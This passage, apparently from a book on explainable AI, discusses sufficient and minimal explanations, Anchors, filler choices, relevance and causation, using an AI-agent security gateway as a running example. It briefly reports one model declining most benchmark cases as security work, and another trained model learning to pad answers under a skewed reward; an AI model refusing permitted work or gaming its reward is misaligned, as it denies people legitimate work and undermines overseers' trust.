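Explanations can be shorter if they tolerate some exceptions. A set of features is *sufficient with threshold δ* if the verdict stays the same with probability at least δ when the other features take random values. With δ = 1, this is ordinary sufficiency. Four kinds of request carry personal data to an external destination, and the gateway blocks three of them. If all four are equally likely, {personal data, external destination} is sufficient with threshold 0.75.

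A set of features that very probably preserves the verdict can be much smaller than one that guarantees it. Subercaseaux and colleagues describe a linear model with 1,000 yes-or-no features. The first has a weight of 1,000, each of the others has a weight of 1, and the model outputs yes if the total reaches 1,250. When every feature is present, a sufficient set must contain the first feature and at least 250 others. But the first feature alone preserves the verdict with a probability above 0.999999, because about half of the other 999 will be present by chance.

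That probability depends on how the omitted features vary. If only 1% of agents had elevated authorisation and half of all payloads contained credentials, independently of each other, the gateway would block 99.5% of requests with personal data and an external destination, compared with 75% under equal odds. The threshold also doesn't show which cases are the exceptions. That may be acceptable to a bank customer who wants to know why people like her usually get rejected, the example Subercaseaux and colleagues use. It is less acceptable at a security gateway, because an attacker will look for the combination that passes instead of choosing requests at random.

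Deleting facts one at a time is also no longer guaranteed to produce a minimal set, because fixing another fact can lower a probability, though it can never destroy an absolute guarantee. For an authorised agent that sends credentials to an external destination, fixing only the external destination preserves the block in five of eight cases, but fixing the elevated authorisation as well preserves it in only two of four. So even when no single fact can be removed, removing several together might leave a set above the threshold. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, therefore distinguish sets from which no single fact can be removed from sets that contain no smaller set above the threshold. In their experiments on decision trees and some other simple classifiers, the two usually coincided, and the first kind was quick to compute. For classifiers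 in general, calculating the probabilities exactly takes too much computation to be practical.

Anchors, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2018, estimates sufficient explanations by sampling. It needs only to run the system, not to look inside it. It starts with an empty rule and adds facts from the case one at a time. For each candidate rule, it holds the chosen facts fixed, varies the rest at random and counts how often the verdict stays the same. It spends most of its samples on the most promising candidates and stops when the samples show with high statistical confidence that a rule holds in, say, 95% of cases. Among the rules that qualify, it picks the one that applies to the most cases. Later experiments tested whether these rules help people predict a system. The rules' logical guarantee is weak. If one random case in 10,000 is an exception, 1,000 samples will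 miss it about nine times out of ten.

Measurements of how often Anchors finds a truly sufficient set differ widely. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues found that its sets were sufficient for 25% of the digits, 3% of the everyday objects and 17% of the traffic signs, though it took about a second or less per image. Bassan, Eliav and Gur report 97.5% for digits and 86.5% for everyday objects. The two teams used different networks, and the second team tested each set with an attack, which searches for small changes that alter the verdict. An attack can miss such changes, so the higher figures are best read as upper limits.

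To avoid the search, Bassan, Eliav and Gur trained a network to output a sufficient set along with its prediction. A second output gives every feature a score between 0 and 1, and the features that score at least 0.5 form the explanation. During training, each case goes through the network twice, the second time with all but the chosen features replaced. Training minimises the sum of three penalties: one for a wrong prediction, one for a prediction that changes on the second pass, and one for high scores, which keeps the set small.

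The network produces the explanation along with its verdict, with almost no extra computation. For digits, the explanation covered 1.4% of the pixels on average, and the attack failed to change the verdict in 99.3% of cases. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the explanations covered 0.5% of the pixels, but the attack changed the verdict in almost one in five cases. The network's accuracy at classifying images rose slightly on digits, but fell by about two percentage points on everyday objects and by 4.7 on ImageNet.

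This training doesn't guarantee that any particular explanation is sufficient or minimal. It also produces a new network, so it can't be used to explain the one a company already uses. Still, the new network can propose a set quickly, and a verifier could check exactly, in a single query, whether that set is sufficient. If it is, the deletion algorithm could start from there.

| Method | What it guarantees | What it gives up |
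|---|---|---|
| Deletion with an exact check | Sufficient and minimal | Speed on large networks |
| Deletion with cautious limits (*FAME*) | Sufficient | Proof that each fact is needed |
| Threshold δ, calculated exactly | The verdict holds with probability δ | The exceptions, and independence from assumptions about how features vary |
| Anchors | An estimate of that probability | Certainty about the estimate as well |
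| Networks that explain themselves | Nothing in a single case | Some accuracy on harder tasks |

### Filling in the omitted facts

All of these methods test a set by holding its facts fixed and giving the omitted features other values. This often produces an input that could never occur, such as a photograph of a dog's ear surrounded by random colours, or a film review with half its words replaced. The network wasn't trained on such inputs, so its outputs for them may reveal little about how it handles real ones.

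The choice of filler can change whether a set counts as sufficient. Bassan, Eliav and Gur tested the sets that Anchors had chosen for handwritten digits. The verdict held for 97.5% of the sets under small adversarial changes to the other pixels, for 91% when those pixels took random values, and for 16% when they were all black. The filler also affected the size of the sets produced by networks they trained to explain themselves. These sets covered 0.65% of the pixels on average after training with random values, and 24% after training with black pixels.

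The choice of replacement also affects explanations for text. One of their networks judged a film review to be negative. When the program replaced the omitted words with a neutral placeholder, a few words such as "don't" and "off" were enough to preserve the verdict. When it used random words instead, the explanation had to include longer phrases such as "really hard", probably because a random word can be positive.

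An exact check has a related weakness, because a single absurd counterexample makes a set insufficient. The algorithm therefore adds facts to exclude cases that no overseer will ever see. A background constraint can remove such cases, as with the credentials that never reach the gateway on their way to an internal service, but someone has to know the constraint and write it down. Restricting the check to small changes keeps an image realistic but leaves other realistic images unchecked. Training a network on partly replaced inputs, as Bassan, Eliav and Gur do, makes its behaviour on them less arbitrary. None of these methods provides a neutral filler, so an overseer needs to know which one the designer chose. "These facts guarantee the block for any request the gateway can receive" and "these facts preserved the block in 95% of random variations" are different claims, even when they cite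 the same facts.

### Asking a language model to find the explanation

A language model can write an audit log in plain English, so a company might ask it to find the explanation too. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Procedure without Judgment*, tested how well this works. They wrote a policy for a gateway much like the one in the running example. Each request has ten features, including the tool the agent calls, the destination, the user's role and the number of earlier violations. Eight rules block requests, and a ninth allows whatever is left. The features allow 124,416 different requests, few enough for a program to list every minimal sufficient explanation of every verdict.

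The rules overlap, so a request usually has suspicious-looking features that appear in no minimal explanation. In one example, an agent with no authentication and two earlier violations tries to email credentials and personal data to a public website, with an intent labelled "destructive". The deletion algorithm needs ten checks and returns the tool, the destination and the credentials as the explanation. Under this policy, violations lead to a block only when the agent asks for administrator access, though an overseer might well have blamed them here. Explanations of blocked requests contain two or three facts, while those of allowed requests contain three to six because they have to rule out all eight blocking rules.

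The language models saw one request and its verdict but never the policy. They had two tools. One returned the verdict on any altered request, and the other reported whether a proposed set was sufficient. Each model had thirty turns to use them and give an answer, which counted as exact only if it was one of the minimal sufficient explanations. In a second round, the prompt also told the models to keep removing any fact whose removal left the set sufficient. Three models completed the same 120 cases:

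| Model | Exact, tools only | Exact, with the instruction to shrink | Sufficient, tools only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58% | 75% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50% | 51% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 43% | 94% |

Sonnet's score mostly reflects its formatting. In 55 of the 120 cases, it twice replied in ordinary prose when the test required a fixed format, so the test program recorded an empty answer. When it did give an answer, the answer was exact 92% of the time without the instruction and 94% with it. But those cases were easier, and Haiku scored 95% on them. A fourth model, Claude Opus 5, treated most of the cases as security work and declined them. It was exact on all 21 that it answered, but these were also easier than average, and Haiku and Sonnet each got 76% of them right. The experiment therefore doesn't show which Claude model is best at the task. All four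 also ran with extended reasoning switched off, so they might do better in ordinary use.

A simple program changes one feature at a time and cites those that reverse the verdict. It was exact in 52% of a smaller set of 64 cases. For the blocked request in the running example, it would cite only the destination, because that is the only fact that reverses the verdict when changed on its own. But the destination alone doesn't guarantee that the request is blocked. The deletion algorithm, which had the same tools as the models, was exact every time.

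Arunkumar and colleagues then trained a small model, with four billion parameters, on 2,000 worked examples of the algorithm. The model was exact in 92% of the 64 cases. Haiku, with the instruction to shrink, scored 81% on the same cases, but 64 cases are too few to tell whether the difference is real. In all three repetitions of a comparison with only 148 training examples per model, a model that learned from the algorithm beat one that learned from correct solutions by Opus and Sonnet.

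The small model's skill did not transfer to other policies. On three published access policies it had not seen, 94% of its answers were sufficient but only 48% were exact. Haiku, with the instruction, was exact in all 47 cases on which both models were tested. The small model had learned to make about ten checks, one for each feature of its training policy, and still made ten for a policy with three features. Another copy, trained on the published policies, scored 92% on those and 28% on the original gateway.

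Further training by trial and reward did not help either. At first the researchers rewarded sufficiency more than minimality, and the model learned to add unnecessary facts. With a corrected reward, accuracy on new cases barely changed in one run, at 56% compared with 53%, and fell to 6% in another. The main policy was the team's own and most of the trained models had only one training run, so the exact percentages may not hold for other gateways. The failure on new policies is more likely to hold, since it appeared in both directions.

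Citing an unnecessary fact and failing to guarantee the decision are different kinds of mistake for an overseer. With the tools alone, Flash-Lite cited about two facts too many on average, but only 6% of its answers were insufficient. Haiku was exact far more often, but a quarter of its answers were insufficient and could have led an overseer to expect blocks that the gateway would not make. A company can catch both mistakes with the checking tool, using one call for the whole set and one for each fact in it, so {credentials, external destination} takes three calls. But a company with this tool can also run the deletion algorithm itself, with one call per feature, and use the language model only for the wording.

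## Check that the cited facts are relevant

An explanation can guarantee a verdict and still cite an irrelevant fact. Philosophers raised this objection against Hempel's model, and it matters more when someone has to act on the explanation. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) warns that a physician who reads an unnecessary symptom in an explanation may lose sight of the symptoms that decide the diagnosis. Requiring explanations to be minimal removes every fact that isn't needed for the guarantee, but this eliminates only some kinds of irrelevance.

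### Hexed salt

In Henry Kyburg's 1965 example, a witch hexes table salt by touching it with her wand, and the salt is then put in water. All hexed salt dissolves in water, so this salt dissolves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the case to show that a derivation can meet all of Hempel's conditions and explain nothing, since the hex is irrelevant. The philosopher Wesley Salmon concluded that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations".

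Suppose we describe the sample by three separate facts, that it is hexed, that it is salt, and that it is in water. The deletion algorithm drops "hexed", because ordinary salt dissolves too. It keeps the other two, because sand doesn't dissolve in water and salt doesn't dissolve on a dry plate. This is the explanation a chemist would want. The algorithm finds it by checking how all salt behaves. If it had only the law that hexed salt dissolves in water, it would have to keep "hexed", because that law doesn't imply that other salt dissolves. For an AI system, a program that holds the whole model can check the other cases.

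Now suppose our vocabulary has a single property, "hexed salt". The explanation then needs both "hexed salt" and "in water", so the irrelevant hex stays in. A program can delete only what the designer has listed separately. At the gateway, the detector might report "credentials in a compressed file" as one label. The gateway would block credentials in any kind of file, but an overseer who read {credentials in a compressed file, external destination} might conclude that the compression was part of the problem. The explanation is already minimal in the designer's vocabulary, so more computation won't improve it, and the designer has to split the label into "credentials" and "compressed file".

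### The man on the pill

Salmon's own example, from 1971, is harder to repair. John Jones is a man who regularly takes birth control pills. No man who does so gets pregnant, so Jones doesn't. Suppose, for simplicity, the pill never fails, so a person does not get pregnant if they are male or on the pill.

Minimality rules out the pair {male, on the pill}, since either fact is enough alone. But {male} and {on the pill} are both minimal sufficient explanations, and they are equally short, so asking for the smallest one doesn't help choose between them. If the deletion algorithm happens to test "male" first, it drops that fact and returns {on the pill}.

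The check for sufficiency holds fixed that the person takes the pill and lets their sex vary. The pill guarantees the outcome for everyone this covers, including women. It is irrelevant in Jones's case only because he is a man, which the check does not hold fixed.

A more sophisticated measure of the same rule would not help either, because the two facts play the same role in "male or on the pill". Someone who saw only which inputs lead to which outputs could not tell which fact is irrelevant in Jones's case. We can tell because we know how the pill works, and accounts that define relevance by causes draw on this kind of knowledge. The same problem arises with a lender's system that declines anyone who is under 18 or has missed payments. If a sixteen-year-old has missed payments, {Missed payments} is a minimal sufficient explanation of the system's decision, but paying off her debts would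 not get her the loan because she would still be under 18.

### Salmon's statistical remedy

Salmon proposed defining relevance in terms of probabilities. Within a population A, a property C is *statistically relevant* to an outcome B if P(B | A and C) differs from P(B | A). For example, taking birth control pills is relevant to pregnancy among women because it lowers the probability, but it is irrelevant among men, whose probability of pregnancy is zero with or without the pills.

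On this account, an explanation gives the probability of the outcome in the whole population, divides the population into groups with different probabilities until no further relevant division is possible, and names the group to which the individual belongs. It is no longer an argument. Suppose the population divides into three groups by their probability of getting pregnant in a given year: men (0%), women on the pill (1%) and other women (20%). Jones belongs to the first group, so the explanation of why he didn't get pregnant doesn't mention the pill.

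This works only because the pill in the example sometimes fails. If it never failed, women on the pill would have the same probability of pregnancy as men, zero, and the two would form one group, "male or on the pill". Jones's explanation would then mention the pill again.

Many AI systems resemble the perfect pill because they always give the same verdict on the same input. The gateway, for example, blocks any fully described request with probability 0 or 1. Requests therefore fall into only two groups, those it blocks and those it passes, and the explanation of any block is the gateway's entire rule. An overseer can read that rule, but can't read the corresponding rule for a neural network.

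Philosophers found other limits. Outside quantum physics, hardly anyone can list all the relevant factors. Recovery from a streptococcus infection depends on penicillin and on whether the strain resists it, but also on the patient's immune system and general health. Probabilities alone also don't show what causes what. Low atmospheric pressure causes a storm and makes a barometer fall. Once we know the pressure, the barometer reading doesn't change the probability of a storm, so Salmon's test correctly discards it. But the same relations of relevance would hold if the barometer somehow changed the pressure, which then caused the storm. Salmon later gave up trying to define explanation in purely statistical terms.

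### Values that are too exact

An explanation can also cite a relevant feature but describe it too narrowly. If a medical classifier's output depends on the patient's height, a minimal sufficient explanation will cite a height of 1.825 metres, even if any height between 1.75 and 1.84 metres would have produced the same output. The extra precision is as irrelevant as the hex, and it makes the explanation nearly useless for prediction, since few other patients are exactly that tall.

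Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023), in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, replace exact values with ranges. Their example is a program that grades students on four marks from 0 to 10. The final score is the higher of a weighted average (quiz 30%, exam 60%, homework 10%) and the mark for an optional project. Scores from 7 up to but not including 9 earn a B. A student gets 5 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for homework and 8 for the project. Her weighted average is also 8, so she gets a B. One minimal sufficient explanation is {quiz 5, project 8}. With those two marks fixed, the average can't rise above 8.5 and the final score can't fall below 8, so she gets a B whatever her other marks are.

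To inflate this explanation, a program takes each cited feature in turn and raises its upper limit in small steps until some case within the limits gets a different grade. It then goes back one step and lowers the lower limit in the same way. With steps of 0.2, the result is a quiz mark from 0 to 6.6 and a project mark from 7 to 8.8. Any student in those ranges gets a B, whatever her other marks. The quiz range also shows that the quiz matters because a higher mark could have brought the student an A. A reader of the original explanation might think that her 5 helped her get the B.

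For categorical features, the program tries adding each of the other values. Izza and colleagues tested the method on random forests for 38 datasets. It widened the explanations for all but three datasets and took about seven seconds on average.

Widening a range in small steps takes time, but large steps can overshoot and leave the range narrower than necessary. Rocha Filho, da Rocha Neto and Rocha (2026), in *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization*, calculate each limit directly. They also found that widening one feature's range as far as possible can leave little room to widen the next, so a second version of their method initially widens some ranges less than it could. On 12 datasets, the second version's explanations covered up to 72.6% more cases than the first's, but took about 56% more computing time.

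*A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features* (Ji and Darwiche, 2023) defines explanations that can cite a set of values for a feature instead of a single value. In its example, a classifier judges Susan, an overweight patient aged 55 or over with blood type A, susceptible to a disease. {55 or over, blood type A} is a minimal sufficient explanation, but the classifier would have reached the same verdict if her blood type were B. A *general sufficient reason* can therefore cite the weaker fact that her blood type is A or B, or any other such fact that is true of the case. The ordinary explanations can still be recovered, since according to *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023), putting the case's own values back into the general ones gives exactly the ordinary ones.

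*Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2026) computes general reasons for classifiers that choose among several diagnoses. In one of its explanations, a patient's high blood pressure appears as "low or high" and his normal heart rate as "normal or high". A doctor can see that this explanation requires only that his blood pressure be abnormal, in either direction, and that his heart rate not be low.

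General explanations can also remove the hex if the vocabulary is rich enough. If the feature "substance" can be hexed salt, plain salt or sand, the general explanation cites "hexed or plain salt", so it no longer depends on the hex. If the only feature is a yes-or-no "hexed salt", the explanation can't cite anything broader. For the same reason, general explanations add nothing at the gateway, whose four features are all yes-or-no.

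### Facts that never occur together

Some facts are redundant only because of what else is true in the world. *Sufficient Reasons for Classifier Decisions in the Presence of Domain Constraints* (Gorji and Rubin, 2022) gives the example of two drugs that doctors never prescribe together. Suppose a classifier flags patients who take drug A and do not take drug B. If we ignored the prescribing rule, the explanation for a flagged patient would have to cite both facts, because the classifier would not flag someone on both drugs. Since no patient takes both, {drug A} is enough.

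To allow for this, Gorji and Rubin treat the classifier as having no verdict on impossible cases, so a sufficient set has to guarantee the verdict only in cases that obey the constraints. Existing programs can compute these explanations if they count every impossible case as receiving the verdict being explained. The condition to explain then becomes "(A and not B) or (A and B)", which simplifies to "A". Counting impossible cases as receiving the opposite verdict can make explanations much longer, because they then have to rule out every impossible combination.

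Gorji and Rubin prove that for every ordinary explanation, there is an explanation that takes the constraints into account, uses no more facts and covers at least as many cases. They tried this on a decision tree trained on 6,945 patients with head injuries to predict whether a patient will recover. The tree records age as seven yes-or-no bands, so one constraint is that exactly one band applies to each patient. Among the cases whose shortest explanation had three or more facts, the share that needed five fell from 44% to 7% when the constraints were taken into account.

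A shorter explanation is sometimes worse. For one patient, the path through the tree listed five conditions, and the ordinary explanation listed four: not in age band 6, not in age band 7, a certain motor score and a certain pupil response. The constraint also allowed an explanation with three facts, which replaced the two about age with "in age band 1". This shorter explanation excludes patients in bands 2 to 5 with the same motor score and pupil response, to whom the longer one still applies. The exact height caused the same problem, but here the cause is the preference for fewer facts. Gorji and Rubin report both explanations because they see no neutral basis for choosing between them. The longer one is more useful to an overseer who has to predict other verdicts.

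A constraint can also let irrelevant facts into an explanation. Gorji and Rubin trained another decision tree to recognise finished games of tic-tac-toe that player X has won. Once they added the rules of the game as constraints, one explanation of a win was that three particular squares were empty and O held a corner. These facts do guarantee that X won, because on such a board O can't have completed a line and the game can't be a draw. But the explanation mentions no Xs, so it leaves out the line that won the game.

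*Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) shows that an explanation may even cite a fact the classifier never uses. For example, a simpler gateway might block every request to an external destination. If the company's partner portal sends requests only to outside firms, {partner portal} is a minimal sufficient explanation for blocking a portal request, although the gateway doesn't check whether requests come from the portal.

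They propose comparing *coverage*, the set of possible cases to which an explanation applies, and discarding an explanation if another sufficient set covers all the same cases and more. {External destination} covers every request from the portal and many others, so they would discard {partner portal}. Checking that no explanation has wider coverage is, as far as computer scientists know, harder than checking sufficiency. The comparison also can't separate two facts that always occur together. Nor does it help with Jones, because some men are not on the pill and some people on the pill are not men, so neither explanation covers all of the other's cases.

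Comparing coverage only among recorded cases is much faster, but the resulting explanations can contradict one another. Cooper and Amgoud imagine a classifier that classifies a mouse as a mammal because it feeds its young on milk, and an eagle as a non-mammal because it lays eggs. Both explanations may fit all the recorded animals, but they contradict each other for the platypus, which lays eggs and feeds its young on milk.

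Relying on constraints is also risky for an overseer. {Drug A} is a good explanation as long as nobody prescribes the two drugs together. If a doctor does so by mistake, the classifier will not flag the patient, but an overseer who relied on the short explanation will expect it to. Part of an overseer's job is to catch such mistakes, so any explanation that depends on a constraint should be shown with that constraint.

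### Relevant to the model, irrelevant to the world

With hexed salt, the only question of relevance is whether the hex affects the dissolving. With an AI system there are two, because a fact can be relevant to the system's verdict without being relevant to the verdict's subject. Schuster and Boge (2025) note in *How can we trust opaque systems?* that most methods in explainable AI explain how a model works, not how the world works. They discuss a proposal by Erasmus and colleagues to treat a network's configuration as the law in Hempel's model, but they doubt that a network instantiates a law. Even if it did, the law would describe the network, so a doctor might learn nothing about a disease from a flawless deduction based on it.

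A skin cancer classifier scored well on its test data, but it relied partly on rulers in the photographs. Dermatologists had placed a ruler beside a mark when they already suspected cancer, so the rulers affected the classifier's verdicts even though they had nothing to do with the disease.

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) mention this case in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, and they looked for the same fault in ordinary image classifiers. They call the fault *overinterpretation*, meaning that a classifier is confident because of details that mean nothing to people. They searched for small sets of pixels that kept the classifier's confidence above a threshold when they replaced all the other pixels with an average value. This test is weaker than the sufficiency defined earlier, since it covers only one way of filling in the rest of the picture.

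They used two standard image collections, CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, less than 5% of the pixels were enough on average for 99% confidence. On ImageNet, about 9% were enough for 90% confidence, and these pixels often lay near the edges of the picture. The pixels for a pizza followed the plate and the table, those for a giant panda included bamboo, and those for a traffic light lay in the sky.

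Carter and colleagues then kept only the top-ranked 5% of pixels in every CIFAR-10 picture and compared networks with people:

| Who classified the pictures | Whole pictures | Selected 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A network trained on whole pictures (ResNet18) | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% |
| Four people | about 94%, from earlier work | 19.2% | not tested |

Guessing would score 10%. The human test used only four people and 100 pictures, but the gap is far too wide for the small sample to explain.

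New networks trained only on the selected pixels also reached about 95% accuracy on test pictures reduced in the same way. Carter and colleagues conclude that the patterns are real regularities in the data, so ordinary accuracy tests can't reveal the problem. This conclusion needs some caution, because a trained network also helped choose the pixels in the test pictures, and the choice itself may have carried information about the class. The selected pixels were also specific to one network. A second ResNet18, trained separately on whole pictures, was only about 26% accurate on pixels selected for the first.

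Carter and colleagues found that the sufficient sets grew when they averaged the outputs of several networks, and also when they randomly blanked out a fifth of the pixels during training and testing. They take larger sets as a sign of less overinterpretation. Blanking out pixels lowered ResNet18's accuracy by a percentage point on normal pictures but raised it by about five points on corrupted ones. Carter and colleagues regard both methods as partial remedies and attribute most of the overinterpretation to the data.

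### What later work found

*Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?* (2022) applies the same test to language models that work with program code. Other researchers questioned what the test shows. *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022) reports an experiment with vision transformers, a newer type of image network. For four random photographs and five random labels, the researchers always found a small set of pixels that made the network more than 90% confident in the label, even when it was wrong. Such a set can't be the reason for the network's original classification, and the search had instead found a way to fool the network, much as an attacker would.

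A meaningless set of sufficient pixels still proves that the network can be confident when the input contains nothing a person would recognise, which is a weakness in itself. The criticism weakens only the further conclusion that the network relied on those pixels when it processed the whole picture.

Findings conflict on whether the size of the set can help overseers spot errors. On CIFAR-10, Carter and colleagues found smaller sets for pictures that the networks got wrong. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) compared 15 ImageNet models and found larger sets for errors. In one model, the sets covered 12.2% of the picture for errors and 7.5% for correct verdicts. The method required only that the top class stay the same, without a confidence threshold, which may explain some of the difference between the studies. Average sizes also ranged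 from 5% to 25% between models, so a size that is normal for one would be odd for another. Until someone explains the disagreement, an overseer shouldn't treat either a small set or a large one as a sign of error.

### How an irrelevant fact can help an overseer

Carter and colleagues argue that if a model relies on meaningless patterns, a faithful explanation method has to report them, even if the explanation makes no sense to an overseer. If a model recognises pandas by the bamboo around them, a method that favours pixels people find plausible would highlight the panda and leave out the bamboo, and its users would wrongly believe that the model works as intended.

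The World Economic Forum's *When AI tries to make sense of nonsense* describes how a developer could test a self-driving car by finding the smallest part of a picture that the car's classifier still recognises as a stop sign. If that part is a tree branch, the car might stop where there is no sign. The explanation is useful to someone looking for faults because it fails to justify the classifier's verdict.

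The same holds at the gateway if the credentials detector is a trained network. Suppose it labels a file "credentials" based on two facts, that the file's name contains "key" and that the file is in the finance folder. Neither fact shows that the file contains a password. An overseer who sees this has good reason to open the file before she upholds the block, and to report the detector to its developers. They can then test it on a harmless file in the finance folder with "key" in its name. If the designer had filtered out facts that look irrelevant, the overseer would have seen only the word "credentials".

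## Check that the cited facts produced the verdict

An explanation can leave out every irrelevant fact and still reverse cause and effect. For example, you can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow doesn't cause the height. Philosophers used this example to object to Hempel's model of explanation, and requiring minimality doesn't answer the objection.

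### The flagpole and the barometer

Suppose a flagpole is 10 metres high and the sun is 40° above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the shadow's length is the pole's height divided by the tangent of the sun's angle, which is 10 ÷ 0.839, or 11.9 metres. This deduction explains the shadow's length. The same law also lets us deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length and the sun's angle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this second deduction appears to meet Hempel's conditions as well as the first does, yet it doesn't explain the pole's height. The pole is 10 metres high because somebody built it that way, whether or not it casts a shadow.

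Neither deduction has a fact to spare:

| Deduction | Fact left out | What could then happen |
|---|---|---|
| From height and angle to shadow | height | A 5-metre pole casts a shadow of 6.0 metres |
| From height and angle to shadow | angle | With the sun at 60°, the pole casts a shadow of 5.8 metres |
| From shadow and angle to height | shadow | A shadow of 6.0 metres belongs to a 5-metre pole |
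| From shadow and angle to height | angle | With the sun at 60°, a shadow of 11.9 metres belongs to a 20.6-metre pole |

So {shadow of 11.9 metres, sun at 40°} is a minimal sufficient explanation of the pole's height, and it is as short as the set that explains the shadow. Salmon's diagnosis was that causation runs only from the pole to the shadow. A definition leaves this out if it mentions only which facts follow from others.

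A deduction can also go wrong by inferring one effect of a cause from another. If a storm always follows a sharp fall in the barometer, {the barometer fell} is a minimal sufficient explanation of the storm, but a drop in air pressure caused both. {The air pressure fell} is an equally short explanation, and if the deletion algorithm tests the pressure first, it will remove that fact and return {the barometer fell}.

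### Changing one thing at a time

The fall of the barometer's needle guarantees a storm only under the background constraint that the needle never falls unless the pressure does. But anyone can push the needle down with a finger, and if we count that as a possible case, the needle's fall no longer guarantees a storm.

The philosopher James Woodward based his theory of explanation on this kind of interference. *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes his view that C causes E if some *intervention* on C would change E or its probability. An intervention is an experimental change to C that can affect E only through C. Sawing two metres off the flagpole shortens the shadow to 9.5 metres, but washing out part of the shadow with a floodlight doesn't change the pole's height.

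Woodward also requires an explanation to show how the outcome would have differed if the cited facts had been different. This excludes John Jones's birth control pills, because he still wouldn't get pregnant without them. In *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, White and d'Avila Garcez (2021) apply the theory to AI and conclude that explaining a verdict requires an approximately true equation relating the verdict to the inputs, along with examples of changes that would alter the verdict. By that standard, {credentials, external destination} is only part of an explanation, because the overseer also needs the gateway's rule, or at least the part that governs requests like this one.

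Intervening on a classifier is usually easy. A program can change any input, run the classifier again and compare the verdicts, and checking for sufficiency means searching through such changes. A classifier also computes its verdict from its inputs, so causation runs only one way and the flagpole problem doesn't arise between them. For example, a block at the gateway can't put credentials into the payload.

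*Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) defines sufficient explanations within causal models, so that people can rely on them when they act. This matters because observing a fact is different from bringing it about. Seeing that a barometer has fallen is enough to predict a storm, but making it fall does not cause one. Beckers argues that different explanations guide action in different circumstances. For example, a security officer who wants the gateway to keep blocking a request needs to know which facts to leave unchanged, whereas the employee who sent it needs to know which to change.

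All this assumes that the facts in the explanation are the system's own inputs. A network that classifies chest X-rays computes its verdict from pixels, but a doctor wants to read about fluid around the lung. The network might be responding to marks that a portable X-ray machine leaves on the picture. If sicker patients are more likely both to be X-rayed with that machine and to have fluid, then the fluid, like the barometer, would go together with the verdict "pneumonia" without producing it.

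Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, propose a way to detect this. They start with pictures that people have labelled with readable features and add the network's verdict on each picture. An algorithm then looks for statistical patterns that only some causal arrangements would produce. It rules out in advance only arrangements in which the verdict causes a feature. For each feature connected to the verdict, it reports that the feature is a cause, that the two share a hidden cause, or that the data are not enough to tell. This test is useful when nobody can edit the fluid out of an X-ray and run the network again. However, it needs labelled data, and its conclusions depend on assumptions about how causes show up in statistics.

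### Two routes to the same block

A cited fact may be an input and still have played no part in the verdict. Philosophers discuss a case in which Billy and Suzy both throw rocks at a bottle. Billy's rock shatters it, and Suzy's arrives a moment later where the bottle stood. Suzy's throw is accurate enough to guarantee that the bottle breaks, but it doesn't cause the break.

If the gateway's program finds grounds to block in the personal data and never runs the credentials check, the credentials are like Suzy's rock. Removing just the credentials or just the personal data won't reveal this, because the gateway still blocks the request either way, so by that test neither fact mattered.

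Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a more careful test for such cases, and their *Causes and Explanations* builds a definition of explanation on it. They describe a system by a set of equations that show what each variable depends on, including the intermediate steps. To test whether a fact caused the outcome, we may suppose that other facts had been different and see whether the outcome then depends on this one. But the outcome must also survive if we restore any of the intermediate steps to what they were in the actual run. For the blocked request, the test works as follows:

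- **Credentials:** Suppose the payload had contained no personal data. The block then depends on the credentials. In the actual run, though, the credentials check reported nothing, because it never ran. If we restore that step, the request passes, so the credentials did not cause the block.
- **Personal data:** Suppose the payload had contained no credentials. The block then depends on the personal data. In the actual run, the personal-data check reported grounds to block. If we restore that step, the gateway still blocks, so the personal data did cause the block.

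The answer depends on how much detail the equations contain. If they include only the four facts and the gateway's rule, there are no steps to restore, and the credentials count as a cause too. So when two sufficient sets are present, a designer can't tell from the rule alone what produced the verdict. She also has to know how the program carries out the rule.

Halpern and Pearl also make explanation depend on what the listener already knows. Roughly, an explanation is a fact that the listener isn't sure of and that would be a cause of the outcome in any situation she considers possible. An overseer who can already see that the destination is external doesn't need to be told.

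Michael Strevens defends minimal sufficient sets in a way that keeps more of Hempel's idea. On his account, a deduction explains an event if it follows the causal process that led to it and contains nothing superfluous. He begins with a detailed description of everything that influenced the event. When a rock breaks a window, most of those influences affect only how the glass shatters. To get the explanation, Strevens removes every premise that isn't needed to deduce that the window breaks, and replaces others with weaker ones that are still enough.

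This pruning closely resembles the deletion algorithm, and weakening a premise resembles widening "height 1.825 metres" to a range. The important difference is that Strevens prunes a deduction that already runs from cause to effect. A designer can imitate this if the gateway logs the facts its program used before it stopped. For this request, the log will list the personal data, the external destination and the lack of authorisation. Those three facts are sufficient, so the deletion algorithm can start from them, and then it can't return the credentials.

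A neural network provides no such short log, because every pixel enters the calculation. The most useful part of Strevens's account here would be his idea that a deduction "mirrors" a causal process, but he leaves that idea largely to intuition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He also forbids explanations that lump together very different processes, such as "a rock or a sonic boom hit the window", and critics doubt that physics offers a principled way to say which processes are alike enough. The gateway's designer can settle both matters by reading the program, but for a large network, someone would first have to find out how it reaches its verdicts.

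### Acting on a symptom

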